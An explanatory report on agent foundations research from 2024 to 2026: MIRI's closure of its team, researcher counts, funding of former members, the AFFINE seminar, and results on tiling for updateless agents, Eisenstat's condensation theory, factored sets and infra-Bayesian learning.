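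It is unclear whether Eisenstat stayed at MIRI throughout or left with the team and came back. Either way, MIRI did not part with everyone who had worked on agent foundations. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) reported that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Besides Eisenstat and Fallenstein, two people on the 2026 list had the title "Researcher", which could mean alignment or governance. So between two and four of the 26 people listed were probably doing alignment research, not counting any time Yudkowsky and Soares spent on it.

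The former communications manager left MIRI to study natural abstractions with John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Asked about MIRI's priorities, the manager said that MIRI had never stopped doing alignment research but that it had become a much smaller part of its work. A reader then asked how many full-time equivalents that meant, and the manager declined to answer.

### Eighteen researchers, then eight

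A September 2025 attempt to count everyone working in AI safety came to about 620 FTEs in technical research. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organizations, then looked at each one's website, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made what they called an intuitive guess. The compiler categorized four of the organizations as agent foundations.

| Organization | Active | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
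| MIRI | 2000 to 2024 | 10 |
| Dovetail | from 2022 | 5 |
| CORAL | from 2017 | 2 |
| Orthogonal | from 2023 | 1 |

By these figures, agent foundations fell from 18 FTEs to 8 when MIRI closed its team, or from about 2.9% of technical AI safety researchers to 1.3%. The rest of the field was growing quickly; the same compiler had estimated only about 300 technical FTEs in 2022.

The figure of 10 for MIRI is unreliable. The compiler gave each organization a single number and applied it to every year since its founding, so the count lists ten technical researchers at MIRI even for years when Yudkowsky was the only full-time one. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the count's total of about 50 for that year should have been at most 30, and the compiler agreed that it was too high. The ten may also include people who did other kinds of technical research at MIRI.

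The count also mostly covers organizations. It includes two people who work alone, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but leaves out Demski, Garrabrant and Wentworth. If all ten of MIRI's researchers had continued the same work independently, the total would still have dropped from 18 to 8.

The count also omits MIRI's remaining researchers, because it treats MIRI's technical work as having ended in 2024. A separate list of non-technical organizations includes MIRI as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs. That was probably less than half the true number, since MIRI reported about seven communications staff at the end of 2025 and its 2026 staff list has four technical governance researchers. An error that large in the technical list would matter a great deal for a field with so few people.

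Adding Demski, Eisenstat and Fallenstein partly corrects the count, raising it from 8 to 11, and adding Garrabrant, if he continued as planned, makes it 12. The fall is then about a third rather than more than half. This still assumes that MIRI had ten researchers and that the others stopped, and neither is certain.

The total for the whole field is probably too low as well. Readers pointed out that it misses many academics, Chinese institutes and people at AI companies who do safety work without calling it that. One reader noticed that the compiler kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and guessed from the size of the revisions that the true total was 50% to 100% higher than the latest count. With any of these corrections, agent foundations is still about 1% or 2% of technical AI safety research.

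Arb Research's annual surveys can't show how many jobs disappeared, although the first came out in 2023, before the closure, and the third in 2025, after it. The 2025 survey's estimate for research on tiling was one to ten FTEs, which would fit Demski working alone or a team as large as MIRI's. Arb Research used only public information and admitted that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. This makes it particularly hard to compare agent foundations before and after 2024, because MIRI had kept most of its research private by default, while Demski wanted to work more openly once he left. An increase in visible research could therefore mean only that fewer people were publishing more of their work.

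### MIRI's budget

MIRI's spending fell before the closure. Between 2019 and 2023, its yearly expenses were highest in 2020, at $7.7 million, when its staff was largest, and lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million, after it had scaled back the engineering-heavy programme of 2017 (MIRI, 2024). In December 2024 MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserves. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million.

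So MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. Demski later worked out that he needed $144,000 for a year of full-time research. Ten researchers at that rate would have cost $1.44 million, about a fifth of what MIRI spent in 2025 and less than a tenth of its reserves at the end of 2024. The real cost would have been higher, because Demski asked for much less than he could earn elsewhere and the figure excludes offices and administration. MIRI had not given lack of money as a reason for the closure, and its accounts are consistent with that.

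MIRI's median forecast for 2026 was $8 million, made up of roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of MIRI's governance work, and MIRI did not give a separate amount for alignment.

MIRI had been unsure whether the people who funded its alignment research in 2019 would fund policy and communications instead. It tested this in December 2025 with its first fundraiser in six years, which had a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds. Of the $1.8 million, 62% came from 155 returning donors, so a good part of MIRI's old support continued after the change of strategy.

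The larger sums came afterwards. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and shortly after, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. With the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. They show that MIRI could raise money for its new work, but not that donors preferred that work to agent foundations, because MIRI was no longer asking them to fund a team of theorists.

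### How Demski paid for his research

Demski is the only former member whose search for funding is known in any detail. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he wrote that he had not yet secured any. He had opened a Patreon account, through which supporters could pay him a fixed sum each month. He liked the idea of getting money directly from people who valued his work, instead of regularly having to justify it in grant applications, but he did not expect Patreon to become his main source of income.

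One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to make a salary. That level seems to have been $50 a month at first, so he would have needed 240 of them to reach $144,000 a year. Other readers told him to offer much higher levels, saying that people sometimes give far more than expected if they have the option, and someone soon signed up at $500. By the end of 2024 he was receiving about $2,000 a month, a sixth of what he needed.

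He based the $144,000 on the $100 an hour he could earn elsewhere. He charged 60% of that, which comes to $124,800 for a full-time year, and added $19,200 for health insurance for himself and one dependent. He thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises. More money would have helped up to about $180,000, partly because his office took up half his bedroom.

Institutional funders helped less. In the summer of 2024 Demski applied to SFF and to the Long-Term Future Fund, another grant-maker that supports work on existential risk. SFF gave him a $10,000 speculation grant, which it can make before its full evaluation, and then turned down his main application. By the end of the year the Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer.

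By then Demski had found a private donor. He had drafted a public request for the $144,000 in December 2024 but decided not to publish it. He and the donor needed about six months and some paid legal advice to find a sensible way to transfer the money. In 2025 they settled on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and Demski published the request so that the donor could send him about $100,000 through the site. In January 2026 he reported that he had funding for 2025 and 2026, and began asking for money for 2027.

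Demski was probably better placed than most of his colleagues to continue his research on grants. He had worked in the field for over a decade, had a doctorate and 19 papers, and was among the most highly rated authors on LessWrong. Even so, one donor provided most of his first grant. A less well-known theorist might well have taken a job elsewhere. Demski wrote in his funding request that others who had worked on tiling had moved on, and that he knew of nobody else still working on it except students he planned to teach. He took on four students in spring 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time training programme, and two became co-authors of his paper on trust.

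### Grants from one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was more generous to the field in its next round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended grants, all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. On a fairly broad definition, six of the recipients work on agent foundations.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
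| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |
| Total | $1,667,000 |

This is about 5% of the round, a much larger share than agent foundations has of the field's researchers. At Demski's rate, it would pay for eleven or twelve people for a year, more than the ten FTEs MIRI reportedly had. Some recipients were never on MIRI's team, though, and the narrow definition of agent foundations excludes Wentworth and Lorell, who work on natural abstractions. Without them, the total is $1,179,000. SFF also warned that some recommendations might not become grants.

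The largest sum went to Eisenstat's programme. SFF planned to pay half through MIRI and half through Ashgro, a nonprofit that receives and manages money for projects without their own legal organization. MIRI had rejected fiscal sponsorship for the whole team in 2024, but a year later it was due to receive restricted money for one researcher's programme. Eisenstat is also on MIRI's staff list, so this may be how MIRI pays for part of his work.

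Bourgon and Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, were two of the six evaluators on the round's main panel. Each SFF evaluator estimates how useful additional money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to rely on each evaluator. The main panel accounted for $634,000 of the $1,667,000, including $251,000 for Eisenstat. SFF did not publish individual evaluators' estimates, so it is impossible to tell whether Soares supported these grants. He had stopped expecting agent foundations to produce results in time, but he could still have thought it worth funding with money from outside MIRI.

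MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000 in the same round, nearly as much as the other six combined. All but $46,000 of that came from a different panel, which included neither Bourgon nor Soares.

### The attempt to build a shared home

When MIRI announced the closure, the supporter who was looking for a fiscal sponsor thought an arrangement would probably work out for most of the researchers. The short-term plan was an umbrella organization that would host people with separate agendas and might later grow into a more organized team. Another reader agreed with starting that way but warned against trying hard to settle on a common agenda, arguing that one should emerge from the research, if at all.

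No organization of this kind seems to have taken in the former team. Demski raised his own money, and Eisenstat's funding is divided between MIRI and Ashgro. The closest thing to a shared institution is AFFINE, which Mateusz Bagiński created and runs with Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer of Orthogonal. So far it has mainly trained people.

AFFINE held its first seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague, and paid for accommodation and food. Thirty people took part. The mentors included Demski and Kosoy, two leading researchers of the older generation, but good mentors were scarce, and the organizers relied mostly on participants teaching each other. They built an app in which people could list topics they were willing to explain, such as quantilization, and others could book a session.

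The organizers did not want research papers. Their funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, said they did not expect new and promising results in so short a time. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, funders and training programmes reward work that looks finished within months, which pushes newcomers to adopt someone else's framing of the problem. The participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output. Halfway through, the organizers paused the programme to tell them they were focusing too much on producing it.

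The retrospective also gives a reason to train theorists while AI systems are becoming good at mathematics. AI models improve fastest on well-specified problems with checkable answers, so the scarce skill will be finding the right problem to give them. Demski is quoted as finding that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point, after which he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". If other theorists have had the same experience, the number of researchers is a worse guide to research output than it was in 2024.

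On average, participants rated how likely they were to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, and a month later each was still in touch with about seven others. These are good figures for a retreat, but they don't show whether any of the thirty will become researchers. Several never intended to, and came because they worked, or wanted to work, in governance or communication. They told the organizers that the seminar had been more useful than events designed for governance. The organizers first saw the presence of non-researchers as a flaw, but then decided to invite more of them.

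AFFINE's finances were modest compared with MIRI's. In mid-2026 its three organizers asked for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared the next event. AFFINE had scheduled a second seminar for January 2027, wanted to start a longer fellowship, and was discussing a collaboration with PIBBSS, which runs interdisciplinary research programmes in AI safety. In the long term, it hoped to build a hub that would create and support research organizations. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) had listed preparing people to start such organizations among the seminar's goals, because the organizers expected funding to become abundant by early 2027 at the latest.

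## 2024 to 2026: what former members of the team went on to prove

Researchers from MIRI's old team have published on three main subjects since 2024. Abram Demski proved that, under strong assumptions, an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite its own decision-making. Sam Eisenstat, who is still on MIRI's staff list, proved that two minds that organize the same information efficiently must use concepts that translate into each other. Scott Garrabrant extended a theory for inferring causal order from probabilities. All three results bear on questions that were open in 2021, but none settles any of those questions.

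### An easy theorem about updateless agents

In MIRI's early work on tiling, agents acted only on proofs, and Löb's theorem kept them from trusting successors that used the same mathematics. Demski lost interest in that approach because he thought results about probabilities could be strong enough, with workarounds that looked less suspicious. UDT was the obvious theory to try because a UDT agent already does what it would have committed to in advance, so it should not need to bind itself by rewriting its code. But as far as Demski knew, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT since Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009.

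Demski and colleagues drafted *Understanding Trust* in 2024 for ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and completed it in March 2025. They call their results mathematical sketches. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times.

In their model, a policy is a table with one action for every observation the agent might make, and an observation includes everything in the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite other entries in the table. Each self-modification has a harmless look-alike. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to, and no observer could tell the difference. The effective policy is the table the agent follows after all the overwriting.

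In Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent picks a whole policy at once. UDT 1.1 tiles if the world is fair, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on its effective version, the behaviour it leads to. Suppose a robot considers rewiring itself on Monday so that it will refuse a job on Tuesday. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and refuse on Tuesday anyway. Both policies lead to the same behaviour, so they have the same value and the robot has no reason to prefer the rewiring. The same argument applies to every self-modification.

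The theorem has to assume some form of fairness, because a hostile world could punish agents for tiling. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for running on code written in C++ rather than Python. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent might still rewrite itself if it expected to do exactly as well afterwards.

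The proof is short because a UDT 1.1 agent never has to trust a later decision. It chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation, so on Monday it already knows what it will do on Tuesday. No real agent could plan this way, because there are far too many policies to compare. Vingean reflection is about agents that can't know their later decisions in advance, like a chess beginner who trusts a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves.

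### Trusting a decision one can't predict

Under Dai's original theory, UDT 1.0, an agent chooses only its response to the observation it has just made and stays uncertain about its other responses. This is more realistic, but it has a flaw that Dai found in 2010. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, learns that this is its second try and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it presses red on the other try with probability q, then pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is above two-thirds. An agent that starts with q above two-thirds presses red both times and gets $5. It would gain by rewriting itself to follow UDT 1.1, so UDT 1.0 does not tile in cases like this.

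Demski and colleagues first excluded such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. A tiling theorem follows almost immediately. They found it unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only through a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem has five assumptions instead:

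- Limited self-modification: rewiring changes the robot's response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force the robot to rewire itself again.
- Fine-grained fairness: rewiring on Monday to force an action on Tuesday is worth the same as pretending to rewire on Monday and taking that action on Tuesday anyway.
- Action coordination: the robot is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination of a Monday and a Tuesday action. This excludes the red and green buttons.
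- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the robot is certain that on Tuesday it will take the action with the highest expected utility, but it need not know which action that is.
- Faith in joint argmax ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest score): the robot expects at least as much from "the best Monday action, then whatever comes out best on Tuesday" as from the best combination it could name outright.

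Suppose the rewiring would force the robot to take the coast road on Tuesday. The proof then goes as follows.

1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then taking the coast road anyway.
2. Pretending and then taking the coast road is one combination of a Monday action without rewiring and a Tuesday action. It is worth no more than the best such combination.
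3. By faith in joint argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best Monday action followed by whatever Tuesday action comes out best in the joint comparison.
4. By action coordination, that Tuesday action is the one that looks best by itself.
5. The robot already knows that it will take the Tuesday action that looks best, so adding this as a condition changes nothing. What remains is the value of the best Monday action without rewiring.

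In symbols, E(u | Monday = rewire) ≤ max E(u | Monday = a), where u is the robot's utility and a can be any action except rewiring. The robot concludes this from how it will decide on Tuesday, without predicting the decision. The theorem is therefore a partial answer to when an expected utility maximizer can trust a successor it cannot predict.

### How much the theorem assumes

Faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot currently values the coast road at 8 and the hill road at 6, but has not yet worked out which one its Tuesday calculation will favour. It might then expect only 7 from taking whichever road the calculation favours, whereas the assumption requires it to expect at least 8. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. An agent that had finished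 all its calculations would meet the requirement automatically, but Vingean reflection is supposed to be about agents that have not finished them.

The proof also requires the robot to have beliefs about its own beliefs. The probabilistic logic from MIRI's November 2012 workshop could handle these without contradiction, but no computer can run it. The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and colleagues expect to relax them considerably but not remove them, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

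Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), changes how the model treats self-modification. The first paper treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions with known and certain effects. In the new model, any action may disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability the agent estimates. For example, a warehouse robot that lifts a crate may pull out its own power cable. The new model is closer to an embedded agent's situation. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

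The idea came out of a conference at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Demski's notes on writing the paper (2025), he gave a talk there on tiling, and Garrabrant got excited about improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. Communication presumably helps the instances coordinate, since they can tell each other which button they will press instead of guessing.

The definition of trust also applies to humans and AI systems. A human's trust in an AI system depends on whether the human would have cause to wish the system were different, which is a version of the alignment problem. An AI system that trusts a human has no wish to change what the human will do, even if the human is about to shut it down, and Demski hopes to learn about corrigibility by studying this kind of trust. But the two theorems are about an agent's trust in its own later decisions, where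 the goal stays the same. In his funding proposal on Manifund, Demski wrote that he could imagine researchers completely solving the problem of logically uncertain agents without learning much about trust between humans and AI, because that problem mainly concerns AI systems whose values are already fixed. He plans to later study people who are unsure of their own values, and AI systems that serve several people who disagree.

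Very few people work on tiling, though a small group still joins Demski's weekly meetings. He has mentored at MATS, a research training programme, which lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. James Payor returned to agents that act on proofs in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). He showed that a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe fails to prove itself safe, and that a small change to the rule restores its self-trust.

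### Updateless agents that are still calculating

A more realistic theorem would cover agents that have not finished thinking. Demski and colleagues want to base one on logical induction, but logical induction fits badly with UDT. A UDT agent acts on the beliefs it started with. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has not had time to make them coherent, so a commitment based on them would be more or less arbitrary.

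A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests how to avoid this. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails, but the coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11, where the average loss ($10 × 10/11) equals the average gain ($100 × 1/11). If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay as though the coin were fair.

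A good UDT agent learns from evidence unless something important depends on what it would have done without that evidence. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat their own calculations the same way. An agent would then act on whatever it had worked out, even if its starting beliefs were poor, unless it had a good reason not to.

They do not yet know how to write this down, because nobody has clearly defined what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence that lists all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Eisenstat's modification, Bayesian logical induction, extends the prices to such long sentences in a consistent way. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions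 would give a usable UDT and a tiling theorem. Eisenstat had already obtained a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for such reasoners, but *Understanding Trust* describes it as not a very good one, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem. It therefore remained an open question how an agent can commit to a policy before it has done the relevant mathematics.

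*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the strongest assumption in *Understanding Trust* by letting the agent undervalue "whatever comes out best", as long as the shortfall averages to zero over a long series of decisions from which the agent learns. In the example of the two roads, the robot could start by expecting 7 instead of 8. The paper also finds four places where the original proof requires an agent that knows all of logic, and reduces these requirements to one condition on the agent's beliefs. This is an improvement, but the guarantee is about a long-run average, and an agent might switch on a powerful successor only once.

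### Condensation, a theory of concepts

By January 2026, Demski's main hope was that researchers would come to understand concepts well enough to define agency, alignment and corrigibility for an agent whose picture of the world keeps changing. He based most of that hope on Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts*.

Eisenstat's condensation organizes data so that people can answer questions about it by reading as little as possible. It is an alternative to compression, which in Claude Shannon's information theory means storing data in as few bits as possible, and which usually leaves the data unreadable until somebody unpacks all of it. In *Condensation*, a review of the paper, Demski (2025) compares Eisenstat's approach to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the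 clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag, so the aim is to keep the pile small. A notebook on differential equations, for example, should carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the notebooks on those subjects don't have to repeat the material.

Kirchner (2026) worked through a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then each chosen at random from the two in that topic, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. Each word contains two bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The three words together contain only four bits because they share a topic. The table compares three ways of storing them.

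| Question about | Bits needed | Read if each word is stored whole | Read if all three words share a topic note | Read if only words 2 and 3 share a topic note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The scheme with one topic note for all three words is the only one that never makes anyone read more than necessary. So the score rewards both finding the concept "topic" and attaching it to exactly the words it is about.

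In the general theory, the "givens" are random variables X₁ to Xₙ that represent the answers to questions. A scheme has a "latent" variable L(A) for each group A of givens, though many latents may be empty. The latents whose groups include Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ. The score for a set of questions B is the sum of H(L(A) | latents above A) over every group A that overlaps B. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value, and a latent is above A if its group contains all of A and more. The score counts only what a latent adds to those above it, because anyone who reads the latent must also read those. By Shannon's theorem, the score is at least H(B), the information in the answers. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every B.

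Eisenstat's main result is that perfect condensations of the same givens agree. For any group A, the bundle of L(A) and all the latents above it contains exactly the same information as the matching bundle in any other perfect condensation, so each can be worked out from the other. If one mind records whether the words are animals and another records whether they are tools, each can translate the other's concept into its own.

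### When the match is imperfect

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains when a perfect condensation exists. One requirement is that any single given in a group must determine the group's latent on its own. The three words meet this requirement, since "cat" alone reveals the topic. Most concepts don't meet it. For example, a single toss does not reveal a coin's bias, though a thousand tosses nearly do.

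Eisenstat therefore proved a more general theorem for schemes that do not reach the minimum. In such schemes, information about a concept may have leaked into neighbouring ones, so recovering it may take a larger bundle from the other mind's scheme. The theorem limits how much information can still be missing.

Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a class of cases, called almost perfect condensations, in which this limit is small. His example is a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls. One observation gives little information about either die, but enough observations together determine every bias. If the concepts are also well separated, meaning that no two apply to nearly the same set of observations, the concepts in two such schemes should match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of concepts from one scheme still determines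 each concept in the other.

Ordinary scenes are harder, such as a picture of a tree with one concept for the whole tree and another for a branch. For the two concepts to count as well separated, the tree must be recoverable without looking at the branch. That requirement is reasonable if the branch is tiny, but less so if it is half the tree. Eisenstat lists such medium-sized effects as an open problem. He also admits that parts of his definition are somewhat arbitrary and that he needs less artificial examples.

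Eisenstat had left open how almost perfect condensation relates to the original score. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a 2026 post by a fellow at Iliad, offers a way to unify them. Gillen and Chiang connected condensation to natural latents, John Wentworth's account of concepts that different minds share. They showed that Wentworth's agreement theorem is a special case of Eisenstat's.

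### Demski's doubts, and a first test

Demski sees two uses for condensation in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Researchers could condense a network's internal activity into readable concepts, or they could design new kinds of models that organize information this way from the start. He also lists several problems. Some data has no good condensation, even approximately. Like many models of rationality, the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is artificial, and Demski found little justification for it except that it leads to good theorems. If the clerk could choose what to fetch, the best scheme would be to store the answer to each question separately, and shared concepts would disappear. Demski suggests that penalizing storage as well as reading might bring them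 back.

A reader of the review worried more generally that mathematical theories of alignment tend to rely on questionable assumptions, which narrow the theorems in ways that are easy to misread, and to leave out something vital, such as how much computation is needed. The reader admitted that this was an indirect impression. The criticism fits condensation fairly well, though the theory does have a precise result that people can try out on examples.

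The agreement theorem is also of limited use for alignment because it compares two ways of organizing the same givens with the same probabilities. It does not apply if a human and an AI system start from different questions. Kirchner's experiments show how much the choice of givens matters. He took the givens to be positions in a stretch of text and looked for shared concepts in language models' activity. On random web text, no method found any, probably because the fifth word of one random passage has little in common with the fifth word of another.

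He had more success with simpler data. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an artificial dataset with seven planted concepts, it got 86% of the way from the trivial score to the best possible one. On the openings of children's stories, it also did better than principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions in which the activity varies most.

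To Kirchner's surprise, PCA won on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. Each method could use four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder's features each picked out a single word, so together they carried only about 0.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify one word in 50. PCA's features were each active for about a fifth of the words, and four such features can carry up to 2.9 bits. The score therefore does measure something about how well a set of features fits the data. But Kirchner did not test Eisenstat's claim, which is that two sets of features that both score well will agree. Kirchner suggested testing it by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing them, which would take little compute.

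Condensation bears on two of the questions from 2021 but does not yet answer either: how to combine descriptions of the world at different levels, and what to do when a goal refers to something that a better description leaves out. The second requires an agent to translate its goal from the old concepts into the new ones, and the theorem guarantees a translation only when both sets of concepts organize the same information well. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) developed the idea further, and at least six people have now published on the theory, some during short research residencies. Arb Research's 2025 survey estimated that natural abstractions as a whole, including condensation, had one to ten full-time equivalents working on it.

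### Inferring which of two things came first

Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to infer causal order from probabilities. Judea Pearl's methods can often do this with three or more variables, but with only two correlated variables, they can't show which one influences the other.

Garrabrant describes each possible state of the world as a combination of settings on independent dials, which he calls factors. Every combination of settings gives exactly one state. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are independent if their histories share no factors. X comes before Y if X's history is only part of Y's.

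Suppose somebody sends a 0 down a noisy line 80% of the time and a 1 otherwise, and the line flips one digit in ten at random. An observer sees two columns of digits, X (sent) and Y (received), without knowing which is which. Both are 0 in 72% of cases and both are 1 in 18%. X is 0 and Y is 1 in 8%, and the reverse happens in 2%. Let Z be whether the two digits differ. They differ 10% of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so Z is independent of X. It is not independent of Y, because the digits differ in 31% of the cases where Y is 1 and in only 3% of those where Y is 0. The observer can now reason as follows:

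- X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
- Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is also in the history of Y or Z. None is in Z's, so all of them are in Y's.
- By the same reasoning, X and Y determine Z, so all the factors in Z's history are in Y's too.
- Y's history therefore contains everything in X's and something more, so X came before Y.

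The observer has to assume that the independence of X and Z is not a coincidence. If the sender had used 0 and 1 equally often, Z would have been independent of both columns, and the same argument would have put each column before the other. At least one of the two independences would then be a coincidence, and the observer could not tell which from the data.

In *Factored space models* (2024), Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four co-authors developed the theory for variables at several levels of description, such as the pixels of an image and the positions of the objects in it. Because the pixels completely determine the positions, in general none of Pearl's graphs correctly represents all the independences among such variables. The paper's main theorem is that two variables have no factor in common exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. This is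 progress on models with several levels, but the 2021 question was about descriptions that don't quite agree, and in a factored space the higher-level description is always an exact function of the lower-level one. It is unclear how many people still work on this theory.

### Doing the mathematics with AI systems

Demski used *Communication & Trust* to test how much Anthropic's Claude 4 could help him flesh out a theorem. He began with an informal proof sketch that turned out to be wrong, then discarded several drafts of the formal version and started again. In 2026 he described spending two months on "vibe research", a term modelled on vibe coding, in which a programmer describes a program and an AI model writes it. Kirchner credited Claude with most of the code for his experiments and took responsibility for any mistakes in interpreting them.

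Demski has not measured how much faster he works, and the speed-up probably varies a lot between tasks. He says many of his smaller goals are ordinary mathematical problems, but a new tiling theorem takes a new idea, and finding one requires philosophical skill. In *Understanding Trust*, for example, anyone can check the five steps of the main proof in a few minutes. The harder work was choosing assumptions that let an agent trust its later decisions without predicting them, and Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax almost a violation of that requirement.

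## 2024 to 2026: which problems other groups took up

People outside MIRI's former team now work on eight of the ten questions that were open in 2021, though they have changed three of them. Little of this work was a response to the closure. Vanessa Kosoy had set out her learning-theoretic agenda by July 2018, John Wentworth was writing about natural abstractions by 2021, and Cole Wyeth had a grant to study universal AI in September 2023. In the most ambitious paper since the closure, a team at Google sought a theory of how AI systems learn alongside one another.

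Kosoy and Wyeth both start from a problem that Demski and Garrabrant described. A learner's usual guarantees hold only if one of its hypotheses is exactly true, and an agent smaller than its world can't store such a hypothesis. Kosoy lets hypotheses be incomplete, while Wyeth looks for a list of hypotheses large enough to include agents like the learner itself.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

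In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. It doesn't specify which distribution will apply, or even that the same one will apply every time. The agent values each action by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in that action's set, and picks the action with the highest value.

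Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a robot that works around people. Fixed probabilities describe inanimate objects fairly well, but people are less predictable and may react to what the robot did earlier. Suppose the robot can deliver a parcel through a tunnel, which is always worth 5 points, or along a street, which is worth 10 points if it is clear and nothing if pedestrians block it. The robot's hypothesis is that the chance of a clear street is somewhere between 40% and 90% and may change from day to day. The street averages 4 points in the worst case, so the robot takes the tunnel. A Bayesian robot that considers every chance in that range equally likely expects 6.5 points from the street and takes it, but may average only 4 if pedestrians learn to step in front of it.

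This caution loses the robot points if the street is clear 85% of the time, but the robot can learn. Suppose it also considers a narrower hypothesis, that the chance of a clear street is always between 80% and 90%. Both hypotheses are true, and the narrower one guarantees 8 points a day. A good learner must eventually average about 8 points a day or more, whichever true hypothesis it favoured at the start.

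Kosoy and her co-authors measure learning by regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. A robot that always takes the tunnel has no regret if the wide hypothesis is the only true one on its list, even after a year in which the street was nearly always clear. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, acknowledge that this standard is easier to meet than the common one, which compares the learner with the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy used it because, in some problems with many steps, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, so no learner could do well by the common standard.

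### Sticking to a plan

An agent that plans for the worst case may abandon a good plan as soon as it learns something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $9. If not, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, bets on red or black, and gets $9 if the bet is right.

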